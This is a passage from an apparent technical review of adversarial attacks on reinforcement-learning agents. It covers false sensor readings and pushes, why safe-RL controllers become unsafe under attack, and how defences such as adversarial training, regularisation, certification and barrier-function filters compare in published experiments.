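The true figure would usually be far lower, because step 4 allows every later time step to be unsafe even though the attacker has stopped. If the worst action led to ten unsafe time steps before the car recovered, shifting 5% of the probability to it would add a cost of about 0.5. The factor of 2 is also unnecessary. Any probability added to one action is taken from others, and costs are never negative, so D × max Q_c would be enough.

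Liu and colleagues interpret the p_s term as a reason for agents to keep their distance from unsafe states. The advice is sensible, but the bound hardly supports it, because raising p_s from 0 to 1 only increases the bound from 19.9 to 20.0.

For an attack on every step, their bound is

$$V_c^{\pi\circ\nu} \le \kappa + 2L\varepsilon C_m\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma} + \frac{4\gamma L\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}\right)\left(\max_s p_s + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right)$$

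With the same numbers and κ = 5, this comes to about 162,000, although the discounted cost can never exceed 200. The bound is useful only if Lε is below about 0.0012. Liu and colleagues call their bounds tight, but only in the weak sense that the added cost goes to zero when L or ε does.

*Improve Robustness of Reinforcement Learning against Observation Perturbations* (2023) gives a bound on lost reward similar to that of Zhang and colleagues, but in terms of the KL divergence. The constant in this bound is about 14,000 times the largest single reward when the discount factor γ is 0.99.

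Bounds like these show that a smooth enough policy is safe from small false readings, but it takes an experiment to show that a sharp policy is vulnerable. In *On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2024) built policy networks whose Lipschitz constant can't exceed a chosen value. Here the constant limits how far the action itself can change, rather than its probability. In one task, a motor had to swing a pendulum upright and hold it there. An ordinary network learned to switch between full torque in one direction and the other. A network with a Lipschitz limit of 4 learned a smoother policy with almost the same return, −157 against the ordinary network's −153.

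When the researchers attacked the readings with ε = 0.11, or merely delayed them by 0.1 seconds, the ordinary policy could no longer hold the pendulum up, while the smoother one wobbled slightly. Across many networks, resistance to attack fell steadily as the Lipschitz constant rose. The pattern was the same in Pong. An ordinary network lost to almost invisible changes in the image, while a network with its Lipschitz constant limited to 10 lost to random noise only when the noise was heavy enough to trouble a human player.

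The task and the training algorithm were the same throughout, so this is good evidence that sharpness causes vulnerability to false readings. But sharpness isn't simply a defect of training, because the best policy for an undisturbed pendulum is itself sharp, and a limit of 3 made the controller worse even without an attack.

The main objection to blaming sharpness is that a changed action needn't be harmful. MAD, for example, failed to endanger the car in Car-Circle. Sharpness explains how an attacker can influence the agent, but not why that influence leads to danger. It also explains little about why agents are vulnerable to pushes. A policy that ignores its observations has a Lipschitz constant of zero, but it would never correct a skid after a push.

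### Situations that training doesn't cover

The second explanation concerns experience:

1. Training adjusts a policy according to the states and sequences of events that occur during training.
2. An attacker can produce sequences that almost never occur by chance.
3. The policy's behaviour in those sequences is therefore mostly untested, and some of it will be bad.

Such a sequence can be very rare under random pushes. Suppose, as an invented example, that a robot falls only if each of seven consecutive pushes comes from a particular one of eight directions. Seven random pushes would match that sequence about once in 2.1 million (8⁷) attempts. An episode with 100 pushes contains 94 runs of seven, so the robot would fall about once in 22,000 episodes. A large training run might include that many episodes, but the falls would barely lower the average return, which is what training maximises.

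Random noise on observations is ineffective for a similar reason. In the linear function with 1,000 inputs that illustrated adversarial examples, small shifts in the right directions changed the output by 1. Shifts of the same size in random directions mostly cancel, and typically change the output by about 0.03. The attacker's advantage over random noise is a factor equal to the square root of the number of inputs, which is about 32 here but only 2 for a controller that has four inputs.

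Domain randomisation, the standard way to widen an agent's experience, varies friction, loads, sensor noise and pushes at random during training so that the agent copes with whatever it meets later. Shi and colleagues suspected that this rarely produces dangerous sequences of disturbances, because each disturbance usually comes from a fixed distribution that doesn't depend on what the robot is doing. They trained a walking robot with random pushes of up to 100 newtons that changed five times a second. A learned attacker with the same force limit still made it fall.

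After further training against learned attacks, the same controller withstood stronger pushes from a new attacker. The robot's ability to stay up therefore depended partly on how the controller was trained. The earlier result alone left open the possibility that no controller could have kept the robot up.

Liu and colleagues' results allow a similar test for false readings, because they trained some constrained agents with random noise on the observations and then attacked them. The table gives the average cost, for which the limit is 5.

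| Task | Maximum cost, no noise in training | Maximum cost, noise in training | Maximum reward, no noise in training | Maximum reward, noise in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 184.0 | 183.8 | 184.1 | 183.9 |
| Drone-Run | 79.0 | 0.0 | 78.8 | 33.3 |
| Ant-Run | 65.6 | 54.5 | 120.7 | 81.0 |
| Car-Circle | 38.6 | 70.9 | 89.2 | 95.2 |
| Drone-Circle | 24.1 | 12.9 | 20.0 | 23.3 |
| Ant-Circle | 67.4 | 35.7 | 80.6 | 54.5 |

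The agents trained with noise still broke the limit in 11 of the 12 cases. The exception was Drone-Run under the maximum-cost attack, but training with noise made that agent more vulnerable when the attacker used MAD in risky states, raising its cost under that attack from 1.8 to 31.4.

Random noise can also be harmful, however. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, noise with ε = 0.10 raised the average cost from 0.1 or less to 12 in DroneCircle and 34 in CarRun. These agents had trained without noise, so they had never encountered even ordinary sensor errors. Training with noise helps more against random noise than against an attack. In CarCircle, it lowered the cost under random noise from 48 to at most 15, but the demonstration-guided attack still caused a cost of 72, compared with 97 for the agent trained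 without noise.

Poor coverage may be worse for safety than for reward. PPO learns only from recent episodes, and by the end of training a safe agent's episodes contain very little danger. In recordings of trained CarRun agents, only about 0.05% of steps had any cost. Such an agent gets little practice recovering from violations, though nobody seems to have measured how much this matters.

Gaps in training coverage probably don't fully explain why false readings work, because networks often handle unfamiliar inputs, and a reading within 0.05 of a real one is hardly unfamiliar. The policy's output must also change sharply enough for that small difference to matter. These gaps better explain why pushes and hostile opponents work, since both can take the agent somewhere new. KataGo had played an enormous number of games and was still vulnerable to the cyclic attack.

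### Small errors that grow

An attacker's small changes can also add up. Suppose an attacker shifts a car sideways by 1 millimetre at every step. If the car's steering removes a tenth of the error per step, the error never exceeds 10 millimetres. If the steering instead enlarges the error by a tenth per step, the error exceeds a metre after 50 steps.

The Lyapunov exponent λ measures this growth for a single, very small disturbance. If the same system starts twice from almost identical states, the gap between the two runs changes roughly in proportion to e^{λt}, so it closes when λ is negative. In the car example, λ is −0.105 for the good steering and 0.095 for the bad.

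*Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Young and Pugeault, 2024) estimated these exponents for simulated robots under three kinds of controller: SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3, which plans with a learned model of the world. SAC and TD3 closed small gaps in simple tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. On a two-legged walker and a running cheetah, all three controllers enlarged them. The robot stayed within a certain range of postures, which limited how far the gaps could grow. Mathematicians call this combination of local growth and overall limits chaos.

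In one example, Young and Pugeault changed the starting angle of the walker's torso by up to 0.0005 degrees. The runs looked the same for about 50 steps, then diverged and ended with considerably different total rewards. An attacker could in principle exploit this sensitivity by nudging the walker towards the trajectory with the lowest total reward.

The exponents were zero with no controller, and Young and Pugeault conclude that the learned controllers cause the instability. The comparison is a little unfair, since a walker that takes no actions lies on the ground, and walking may be harder to stabilise than lying down whatever the controller.

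They then trained Dreamer V3 with a penalty on the spread of its predicted futures, which should lower the exponent. They tested it with random noise added to its observations. The third column shows how many steps a small gap takes to double without the penalty.

| Task | λ, no penalty | Steps to double | λ, with penalty | Reward under noise, with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balance a pole | 0.025 | 28 | 0.023 | Higher |
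| Swing a pole up | 0.015 | 47 | 0.024 | Higher |
| Walker, standing | 0.169 | 4 | 0.065 | Similar |
| Walker, walking | 0.161 | 4 | 0.141 | Higher |
| Walker, running | 0.135 | 5 | 0.111 | Higher |
| Cheetah, running | 0.034 | 21 | 0.028 | Similar |

Young and Pugeault take this as support for their explanation, but the changes in the exponent don't match the changes in reward well. The exponent fell most for the standing walker, whose reward under noise hardly changed, and rose for swinging the pole up, where the reward improved. The penalty seems to help, though perhaps not by reducing chaos.

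Growing errors probably make some attacks easier, but vulnerability doesn't depend on them. An attacker who interferes at every step doesn't need chaos. Jiang and colleagues made a pole-balancing controller fail in every run, although learned controllers can make that task stable. Two runs can also separate without either failing, for example if the walker takes the same steps half a stride later.

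Young and Pugeault measured reward but not safety cost, though one of their results still matters for safety. Under Dreamer V3, the pole-balancing cart had unstable positions but stable rewards, because it kept moving around within a high-reward region. If part of such a region were unsafe, the cart could enter it without any drop in reward.

### Agents that train up to their limit

The fourth explanation applies only to safety. A constrained agent should earn as much reward as its cost limit allows. In a problem with tempting policies, it must use the whole limit to do so.

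The car beside the cliff shows why. Suppose it now chooses at random on each trip, taking the slow lane (reward 6, cost 0) with probability 80% and the shortcut (reward 10, cost 5) with probability 20%. Its average reward is then 0.8 × 6 + 0.2 × 10 = 6.8, and its average cost is 0.2 × 5 = 1, exactly the limit κ.

Liu and colleagues prove that this happens in general:

1. Suppose that the optimal policy π* has a cost below κ.
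2. Take a tempting policy π′. It earns more reward than π* and has a cost above κ.
3. At the start of each episode, follow π′ with probability α and π* otherwise, where α is chosen so that the average cost is exactly κ:

$$\alpha = \frac{\kappa - V_c^{\pi^*}}{V_c^{\pi'} - V_c^{\pi^*}}$$

4. The mixture satisfies the constraint and earns more than π*. So π* wasn't optimal, which contradicts step 1.

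For the car, α is (1 − 0)/(5 − 0) = 0.2. The expected cost of such an agent is already at the limit, so any attack that raises it breaks the constraint.

The result holds for expected cost, not for every trip. The proof also relies on an enlarged class of policies that can remember the outcome of the initial coin toss. A network that reads only the current observation can't do this. Liu and colleagues say the enlarged class is unnecessary in most environments, because some ordinary policy will have a cost of exactly κ. That is plausible, but that policy may not earn the most reward.

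The argument also suggests why small changes can be worse for safety than for reward. An agent with no constraint picks the action at the top of its reward curve, where the curve is flat. If its expected return at speed *v* is 10 − 5(v − 1)², it drives at v = 1, and a change of 0.1 lowers its return by only 0.05. A constrained agent with a multiplier λ instead picks the action that maximizes Q_r − λQ_c, where reward and cost can both still be rising. With Q_r = 10v, Q_c = 2.5v² and λ = 2, it also drives at v = 1, but increasing its speed by 0.1 adds 1 to the reward and 0.53 to the cost. This would explain why the maximum-reward and maximum-cost attacks had almost the same effect on the car in Car-Run.

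Trained agents fit the theory less well. Without an attack, only two of Liu and colleagues' six victims had an average cost near the limit, and those two were not the easiest to make unsafe. The car in Car-Run started with almost no cost but had the highest cost under attack. The drone in Drone-Circle started closest to the limit, but the critic-based attacks raised its cost the least.

However, an agent with an average cost of zero can still be very close to breaking a constraint. The speed limit in CarRun is 1.5 metres per second. A car that always drives at 1.49 has no cost, but an attacker who speeds it up only slightly can make every step a violation. Since the task rewards speed, training should bring the car close to this limit.

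Results from slower cars give some support to this version of the explanation. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks* also tested CarRun agents trained with FOCOPS. Without an attack, their returns were 721 to 794, compared with 853 for the PPO-Lagrangian agent. If return is roughly proportional to speed, the FOCOPS agents drove 7% to 15% slower. They had zero cost under attacks with ε up to 0.10, even when the attacker used gradients through the victim. At ε = 0.20 their cost was 29 to 68, while the faster agent's was 257.

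This doesn't isolate the effect of speed, because the slower agents were also trained with a different method. Another attack may also overcome the margin. Liu and colleagues' maximum-cost attack made a FOCOPS agent unsafe in the same task with ε of only 0.05. Still, an agent's distance from danger probably predicts its response to an attack better than its average cost does.

### Weaknesses that different agents share

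An attacker can often compute a false image for one agent and use it against another. Korkmaz (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies Learn Shared Adversarial Features Across MDPs*, looked for an explanation in agents' high-sensitivity directions. These are patterns that greatly reduce an agent's return when added in small amounts to every image, while random patterns of the same size have little effect.

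Korkmaz computed a pattern from a single frame of an Atari game and added it to every frame of a different episode. In a second test, the pattern came from a different game. Korkmaz computed each pattern once with Carlini and Wagner's method and once with a variant that changes fewer pixels. The table gives the loss of score on a scale where 0 is no loss and 1 is the loss of an agent that always takes its worst action.

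| Game attacked | Random noise | Same game, fewer pixels | Same game, Carlini–Wagner | Other game, fewer pixels | Other game, Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BankHeist | 0.08 | 0.76 | 0.12 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| RoadRunner | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.65 | 0.82 | 0.92 |
| JamesBond | 0.04 | 0.61 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| CrazyClimber | 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| TimePilot | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.02 |
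| Pong | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

Patterns that changed fewer pixels transferred well, even between games that look nothing alike. The Carlini–Wagner patterns transferred much less reliably, so how much agents' weaknesses appear to overlap depends on the attack method.

In JamesBond, one fixed pattern did more damage than a new pattern computed for every frame (0.61 against 0.10). The fixed pattern kept pushing the agent towards the same action, which stopped it from jumping far enough to clear obstacles, while the new patterns caused a variety of wrong actions.

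Korkmaz attributes the vulnerability to agents' reliance on non-robust features, which are image details that help an agent choose the right action but that a tiny change can erase or fake. Training for reward gives an agent no reason to ignore these features, so different agents in the same game learn the same ones. The steady push towards one action fits this account. However, the agents also had similar image-processing networks, which could produce shared weaknesses even between unrelated games. Korkmaz's results were consistent across several variants of the network, but all were versions of DQN.

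Patterns from ordinary agents also harmed agents trained to resist attacks, with losses of 0.40 in RoadRunner, 0.76 in BankHeist and 1.00 in Pong. Korkmaz concluded that the two kinds of agent share exactly the same sensitive directions. But in a later paper, *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Korkmaz (2024) combined the gradients from many frames to find the one direction in which an agent was most sensitive overall, and the two kinds of agent differed. In agents trained to resist attacks, this direction was concentrated in different parts of the screen than in ordinary agents.

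Both findings can be true, because a pattern can harm an agent without being the one that harms it most. But the later work rules out the claim that the directions are identical.

*Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) found that image changes made without any information about the agent, such as blurring or slight rotation, could reduce performance about as much as attacks. Agents' sensitivity to so many structured changes may help explain why a pattern made for one agent often harms another.

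All of this work measured reward in Atari games. For safety, there is some evidence from the demonstration-guided attacks, which worked about as well with another agent's recordings as with the victim's own. But attacks lose some effectiveness without the victim's network. Against the small wheeled robot, using a stand-in's gradients instead of the victim's lowered the average cost under MAD from 84% to 35%. For the demonstration-guided attack, the cost fell from 82% to 65%, but with so few drives, that difference could be due to chance.

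## Whether a defence against one aim protects against the other

Most methods for training an agent to resist attacks are designed to preserve reward, and they may not preserve safety. In the example of the car beside the cliff, suppose a defence guarantees that no attacker can bring the car's reward below the 6 it earns in the slow lane. An attacker can still send the car along the shortcut, which earns more but breaks the constraint. Conversely, if a defence guarantees that no attacker can bring the cost above the limit, an attacker can still make the car stand still and earn nothing.

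A guarantee on reward or on safety would hold against every attacker within the budget, whatever the attacker's aim. A car with a safety guarantee would stay safe even if the attacker only wanted to make it late. But a guarantee on one quantity does not cover the other. Real defences don't provide such guarantees, so researchers need experiments to measure how much a defence against one aim protects against the other.

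### Two ways to train a more robust agent

In adversarial training, an attacker interferes while the agent learns. Liu and colleagues adapted this to constrained agents by solving the usual constrained problem with the attack in place:

$$\max_{\pi} V_r^{\pi\circ\nu} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{\pi\circ\nu} \le \kappa$$

Their procedure repeats four steps:

1. Run the current policy on observations that the attack has altered, and record the rewards and costs.
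2. Update the policy and the multiplier λ with PPO-Lagrangian.
3. Update the reward and cost critics.
4. Recompute the attack from the new critics, and raise its budget a little.

The budget starts small because a strong early attack would keep the agent from exploring. One group of agents trained against the maximum-cost attack and another against the maximum-reward attack.

The other approach, state-adversarial regularisation, comes from Zhang and colleagues' work on ordinary agents. The agent acts on true observations during training, but its loss includes a penalty on how much a false observation would change its behaviour:

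$$\beta \, D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|s) \,\|\, \pi(\cdot|\nu(s))\big)$$

The original version finds the false observation ν(s) with the MAD attack.

This penalty contains neither reward nor cost. If training could bring it to zero everywhere, false readings would have no effect and attacks with either aim would fail. In practice, false readings still change the agent's actions somewhat, and a small change can push a car that drives just under its speed limit over it. Adversarial training with a safety attack would expose the car to those violations and their cost, so it could learn to drive more slowly.

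### What each defence protected

Liu and colleagues trained five agents with each method and ran each agent for 50 episodes per attack. These are the averages for Car-Circle at ε = 0.05, with a cost limit of 5. "Clean" means no attack.

| Training | Clean return | Return under MAD | Cost under maximum-cost attack | Cost under maximum-reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 447 | 181 | 38.6 | 89.2 |
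| Penalty, with MAD | 436 | 324 | 126.3 | 94.2 |
| Penalty, with maximum-cost attack | 439 | 193 | 91.1 | 87.6 |
| Penalty, with maximum-reward attack | 420 | 262 | 99.3 | 83.9 |
| Adversarial training, maximum-cost attack | 270 | 319 | 1.4 | 9.0 |
| Adversarial training, maximum-reward attack | 275 | 318 | 2.2 | 1.7 |

As intended, the original penalty raised the car's return under MAD, from 181 to 324, and hardly lowered its clean return. But the car's cost under the maximum-cost attack more than tripled, from 39 to 126. In Drone-Circle, the return under MAD also rose, from 265 to 523, as did the cost under the maximum-cost attack, from 24 to 73.

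One possible reason is that the undefended car drives so badly under attack that it often stays away from the boundary, while a steadier car keeps circling, so the attacker can steer it across. In Car-Run, however, the penalty helped, cutting the cost from 184 to 14, though that is still nearly three times the limit.

Adversarial training reduced the cost in Car-Circle to between 1 and 2 under the attack each group had trained against, but also reduced the clean return by about 40%. The loss of clean return ranged from 10% in Car-Run to 56% in Drone-Circle. The reward functions probably explain much of the difference between the two car tasks. Reward in the Run task is essentially distance covered, so a car that drives 10% slower loses about 10%. In the Circle task, the formula divides the reward by 1 plus the distance from a circle that extends outside the permitted area. A car that stays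 one metre inside that circle for safety gets less than half the reward of a car driving on the circle at the same speed.

A defence may reduce return less for an agent that is already cautious. In Car-Circle, the FOCOPS cars had a clean return of only 304 before any defence. Training against the maximum-reward attack left that return almost unchanged at 306 and cut their cost under that attack from 49 to 0.8. Their return was still about a third lower than that of the undefended PPO-Lagrangian car.

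### Safe under one attack, unsafe under another

Liu and colleagues point out that an agent whose cost stays within the limit under the maximum-cost attack is safe under every attack with the same budget, because by definition no other attack can cause more cost. However, this applies only to the true maximum, which their attack approximates with a learned critic.

In their experiments, agents trained against the maximum-cost attack stayed within the cost limit under that attack in all six tasks. Under the maximum-reward attack, they exceeded it in five, with costs from 5.3 to 13.5, so the maximum-cost attack can't have been the worst one available. Undefended agents had costs from 20 to 184 under the maximum-reward attack, so much of the protection still carried over from one safety attack to the other.

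Protection against reward attacks was more modest. Liu and colleagues also ran an attack that minimises reward in four tasks. Each cell gives the return under attack, with the change from the clean return in brackets.

| Task | No defence | Trained against maximum cost | Trained against maximum reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car-Run | 497 (−65) | 492 (−34) | 491 (−34) |
| Drone-Run | 265 (−82) | 211 (−62) | 214 (−119) |
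| Ant-Run | 498 (−180) | 548 (−53) | 524 (−96) |
| Ant-Circle | 68 (−90) | 86 (−50) | 87 (−46) |

Attacks reduced the return by less after safety training in seven of the eight comparisons. But in Car-Run and Drone-Run, the undefended agents still earned more under attack than the defended ones because they started from a higher return. The comparisons leave out attackers such as SA-RL, which learn to plan over a whole episode and can do far more damage.

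### Why the penalty can undo learning

Combining the penalty with a safety attack produced agents that earned less than 30% of what the undefended agent earned in 4 of 12 cases. In Ant-Circle, both versions earned less than 1, compared with 187 for the undefended agent.

Liu and colleagues blame the direction in which the penalty changes the agent's behaviour. The maximum-reward attack searches for false observations that make the agent act in a more rewarding way. The penalty then changes the agent's behaviour under those observations to match its less rewarding behaviour in the true state. The reverse never happens, because the training procedure treats the action in the true state as a fixed target.

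Suppose a car drives at 5 metres per second when it reads a gap of 5 metres, and at 6 metres per second when it reads 6 metres. When the true gap is 5 metres, the attacker reports 6 to make the car go faster, so the penalty lowers the speed at a reading of 6 towards 5. Next time, the true gap is 6 and the attacker reports 7, so the speed at a reading of 7 comes down as well. If this happens often enough, it gradually removes the fast driving that earned the reward. The maximum-cost attack can have the same effect, because unsafe behaviour often earns reward.

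### A later test with nearly the opposite result

*Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) tested defended agents that Liu and colleagues had released and found the ranking nearly reversed. The attacker had no access to the victim's network and inferred a safety constraint from recordings. The table gives the average cost at ε = 0.10.

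| Training | CarCircle | DroneCircle | DroneRun |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 96.8 | 43.2 | 65.6 |
| Adversarial training, maximum-cost attack | 65.1 | 43.2 | 108.2 |
| Adversarial training, maximum-reward attack | 66.6 | 29.1 | 210.3 |
| Penalty, with MAD | 56.1 | 15.3 | 28.6 |
| Penalty, with maximum-cost attack | 0.8 | 9.9 | 0.0 |
| Penalty, with maximum-reward attack | 31.3 | 13.8 | Excluded |

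The researchers excluded the last agent because it earned almost nothing even without an attack. The other penalised agents also traded some reward for lower costs. In DroneRun, the researchers report a return without an attack of 553 for the penalised drone, compared with 1,137 for the undefended one.

The budget is the most obvious difference between the two studies. The car agents had trained against changes of up to 0.05 and the drones against changes of up to 0.025, so a test at 0.10 allowed changes two to four times as large. Adversarial training teaches an agent to keep enough distance from danger for a particular budget, and that distance may be too small for a larger one. The researchers also attacked at 0.05, but their table of costs covers only 0.10, so it doesn't show whether the adversarially trained car would have failed at the budget it had trained for.

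The 2026 study also tested only one agent per defence and task, while the earlier one averaged over five. An agent that happened to train well could explain the cost of 0.8, but the earlier results make this unlikely. At ε = 0.05, the five cars trained with the penalty and the maximum-cost attack had an average cost of 91 under that attack. If one of them had averaged about 1, the other four would have had to average about 114, and the standard deviation across all episodes would have been at least 45, but Liu and colleagues report 17.

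Unless the released car came from a different training run, the maximum-cost attack probably made it unsafe at half the later budget. Raising the budget can't weaken the strongest possible attack, so the low figure of 0.8 probably reflects the choice of attack more than the safety of the car. Gradients through the car's own network raised the cost only to 7.5, which is above the limit of 5 but far below 91, so a poor stand-in for that network isn't the main reason the attack failed. The inferred constraint may have pointed the attack in a direction that the penalty happened to block.

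In DroneRun, adversarial training appears to have made the drone less safe. However, the figure of 65.6 for the undefended drone is misleadingly low, because the attack did far more harm when it used gradients through that drone's own network. Episodes were also three times as long as in the earlier study, which left more time for cost to add up.

The attacker could sometimes do more harm than the table shows. Against three of nine agents with adversarial or noise training, an attack built from recordings of an undefended agent was more harmful at every budget than one built from recordings of the target itself.

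On balance, the earlier study is better evidence about agents attacked within their training budget, because it used more agents and gave attackers full access. The later study suggests that protection may not hold against larger budgets and unfamiliar attacks. Running the maximum-cost and demonstration-guided attacks on the same agents at both budgets would settle most of the disagreement.

The conflict also has limited bearing on whether a defence against one aim protects against the other. The penalised agent that did so well in 2026 had trained with false observations from a safety attack, as the adversarially trained agents had. The penalty with MAD, which Zhang and colleagues designed to protect reward, left the car far over its cost limit in both studies.

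### Training against both aims at once

When attackers push the agent instead of falsifying its readings, preparing for one attacker can make it more vulnerable to the other. In the earlier example, a car must stop at a line. Its brakes take 2 off its speed at each step, and an attacker can add or remove 1. From a speed of 4, the car needs 2 metres to stop if nobody interferes. An attacker who wants it to arrive late pushes it backwards, which shortens the distance to 1 metre. The distance grows to 6 metres if the attacker pushes it forwards to make it cross the line.

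A car trained against only the first attacker might learn to brake 1 metre before the line. The second attacker would then send it 5 metres over. A car trained against only the second would brake 6 metres before the line, and the first attacker would make it stop 5 metres short, losing time but breaking no rule.

Dually robust actor-critic (DRAC), the method in Li and colleagues' paper on dual robustness, trains against both attackers. One adversary network learns to lower the return and another learns to lower the safety value, the smallest safety margin on the path ahead. At each step of training, one of the two, chosen at random, disturbs the system. The policy's main objective is to maximise

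$$Q(x, u, a_1) + \lambda(x) \, Q_h(x, u, a_2)$$

where Q estimates the return, Q_h the safety value, *a*₁ is the first adversary's disturbance and *a*₂ the second's. A separate network sets the multiplier λ(x) for each state. Where the agent can still guarantee its safety, it pursues reward as long as Q_h stays at zero or above. Where it can't, λ rises to its maximum and the agent concentrates on making the violation smaller.

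Li and colleagues prove that an idealised version of this procedure finds the best policy when the system is deterministic and has finitely many states. They tested the neural-network version on their cart, racing-car and walker tasks, with five training runs each.

| Agent | Trained against | No attack | Safety attack | Reward attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSAC-Rew | Reward attacks, with a bonus for safe steps | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
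| SAC-Lagrangian, RAC | Nothing | Safe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| SAC-RIS | Safety attacks | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| DRAC | Both | Safe | Safe | Safe |

SAC-RIS stayed safe under the reward attack although it had never trained against one. Theory predicts this for an agent that can withstand the worst disturbance. But SAC-RIS earned considerably less than DRAC, so its safety training didn't fully protect its reward.

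RSAC-Rew violated its constraints heavily even when nobody attacked, because it had only a bonus for safe behaviour and no enforced constraint. Its failure under the safety attack therefore can't show whether training against reward attacks helps safety. A fairer test, which Li and colleagues didn't include, would use an agent that has an enforced safety constraint and trains against the reward adversary alone.

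The only attackers in the test were the two adversaries that DRAC had trained with. DRAC's success shows that it learned to handle those two, but a new attacker trained against the finished agent might find a weakness they had missed. New attackers found such weaknesses in Gleave and colleagues' retrained game players and in Shi and colleagues' simple walking controller. The test was slightly more independent for SAC-RIS, because it had not trained with DRAC's adversaries.

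In these experiments, making agents robust reduced their reward only slightly, if at all, when there was no attack. DRAC earned more than SAC-Lagrangian and RAC even without an attack. In a companion paper, Li and colleagues found that SAC-RIS performed about as well as undefended agents when nothing disturbed it, both on the cart and on a simulated quadrotor that had to follow a circle between two heights. An agent that is pushed can correct its course, so it may need less constant caution than one whose readings are unreliable. However, the agents broke their constraints many times while learning, and Li and colleagues advise training them only in a simulator.

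### Certifying safety instead of reward

An agent that has survived many attacks may still fail under the next one. A certificate proves that no attack within a stated budget can violate a particular property, but it doesn't guarantee any other property. Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik (2022), in *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks*, observe that earlier certificates for learned agents proved either that the agent's actions wouldn't change or that its reward wouldn't fall below some level. They argue that attacks are rare, and that safety matters far more than efficiency when one happens.

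They define the certified budget ε* as the largest budget at which no sequence of false observations can bring the system into an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps. Finding ε* exactly is usually infeasible, so their algorithm computes a lower bound. The agent has two parts: a network that estimates the true state from an image, and a policy that picks an action from that estimate. For a given budget, the algorithm works roughly as follows:

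1. Bound every state estimate that an altered image could produce.
2. Bound the Q-value of each action over that range of estimates, and discard the actions that can't come out on top.
3. Simulate every remaining action, and repeat from each state that results.
4. Certify the budget if none of the simulated paths enters an unsafe state.

Suppose the bounds put the Q-value of braking between 7 and 9, coasting between 8 and 10, and accelerating between 3 and 6. The agent will never accelerate, because the highest possible value for accelerating is below the lowest for coasting. The attacker can therefore cause only braking or coasting, and the algorithm has to follow both.

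The certificate requires a deterministic system, a known starting state, and a simulator that can carry out any action from any state. Training also requires the true state, which a simulator can supply. Gross and colleagues' model checker requires more, because it needs all the transition probabilities. But the number of paths the certificate must cover can grow quickly. If the attacker can choose between two actions at every step, 20 steps produce about a million paths. The guarantee ends after the last step the algorithm checks, and it doesn't cover pushes.

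### Training with every false observation at once

Wendl, Koller and colleagues (2024), in *Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning*, object that adversarial training makes an agent robust only to the attacks it meets. Their method computes the set of all actions an attacker could cause and penalises the agent when this set is large. For example, if a controller's action is 3 times the speed reading minus 2 times the gap reading, and each reading can be wrong by up to 0.05, the action can change by at most 0.15 + 0.10 = 0.25 in either direction, so the set of possible actions has a width of 0.5.

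Computing the exact set of actions an attacker can cause takes too long for large neural networks, so the method uses a somewhat larger set that certainly contains the exact one. Proving that every action in the larger set is harmless therefore proves it for every action an attacker can cause. If the larger set contains a harmful action, the result is inconclusive, because it may be an action no attacker can cause.

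During training, the penalty is proportional to the logarithm of the set's width. This makes the method similar to state-adversarial regularisation, except that it uses the whole set of false observations instead of a single one. A narrow set isn't enough for safety, because even a small change of action can send a car over the edge if it is driving along a cliff. Safety requires a second step, in which verification software follows the possible states through a model of the system and checks that none is unsafe.

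Wendl and colleagues could verify their agents for perturbations up to nine times as large as for agents with standard training. In one navigation task, the standard agent hit an obstacle under small perturbations, while the researchers proved that the robust agent would avoid it as long as the real sensor error stayed within the assumed bound. They trained the agents to maximise worst-case return, so any safety guarantee depends on checking the finished agent against the safety rule separately.

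### Filters against pushes

A robust control barrier function protects safety without retraining the policy. Oh and colleagues use it as a filter between the policy and the motors. At each step, the filter picks the action closest to the policy's choice that satisfies

$$\min_{d} Q(x, u, d) \ge \beta(V(x))$$

where V is the safety value of the current state, Q is the safety value after action *u* and disturbance *d*, and β sets how much of the current value must remain. If V is 3 metres and β keeps 80%, the action must leave a safety value of at least 2.4 metres even after the worst allowed push. With exact values, Oh and colleagues prove that a system that starts in the robust invariant set will stay safe for ever.

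The proof applies only when no push exceeds the stated limit and the filter receives the true state. An attacker who falsifies the sensor readings could therefore defeat the filter.

Exact values are available only for small systems. For a pendulum with two coordinates, Oh and colleagues computed the true set of safe states on a grid, and the learned set nearly matched it. They also computed the worst disturbance separately for each filter they tested, and the pendulum stayed safe in all 20 trials with each filter.

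For a four-legged robot with 36 coordinates, neural networks had to approximate both the safety values and the worst push. The proof then covers only disturbance policies close to the learned one, and only if none of them is more harmful than the learned one. The filter had no failures in 50 trials, but that is still consistent with a failure rate of up to about 6%. To recover some of the lost certainty, Oh and colleagues suggest running statistical tests after training or simulating the next few moments while the robot moves.

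A safety filter can also reduce reward. When an attacker pushed the robot, an older type of filter that intervenes only at the last moment kept switching between the policy and an emergency controller, and the robot often made little progress towards its goal. The barrier function intervened earlier but changed the actions less, so the robot kept walking. An attacker who only wants to delay a robot could exploit the older filter by repeatedly pushing the robot towards danger so that the filter stops it.

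## How to test robustness, and what tests miss

Certificates cover only small systems and short periods, so most claims that an agent is robust rest on tests. Researchers attack the agent in several ways and report the worst result. Let N be the set of attackers they try. Then

$$\min_{\nu \in N} V_r^{\pi\circ\nu} \ge \min_{\nu} V_r^{\pi\circ\nu} \qquad\qquad \max_{\nu \in N} V_c^{\pi\circ\nu} \le \max_{\nu} V_c^{\pi\circ\nu}$$

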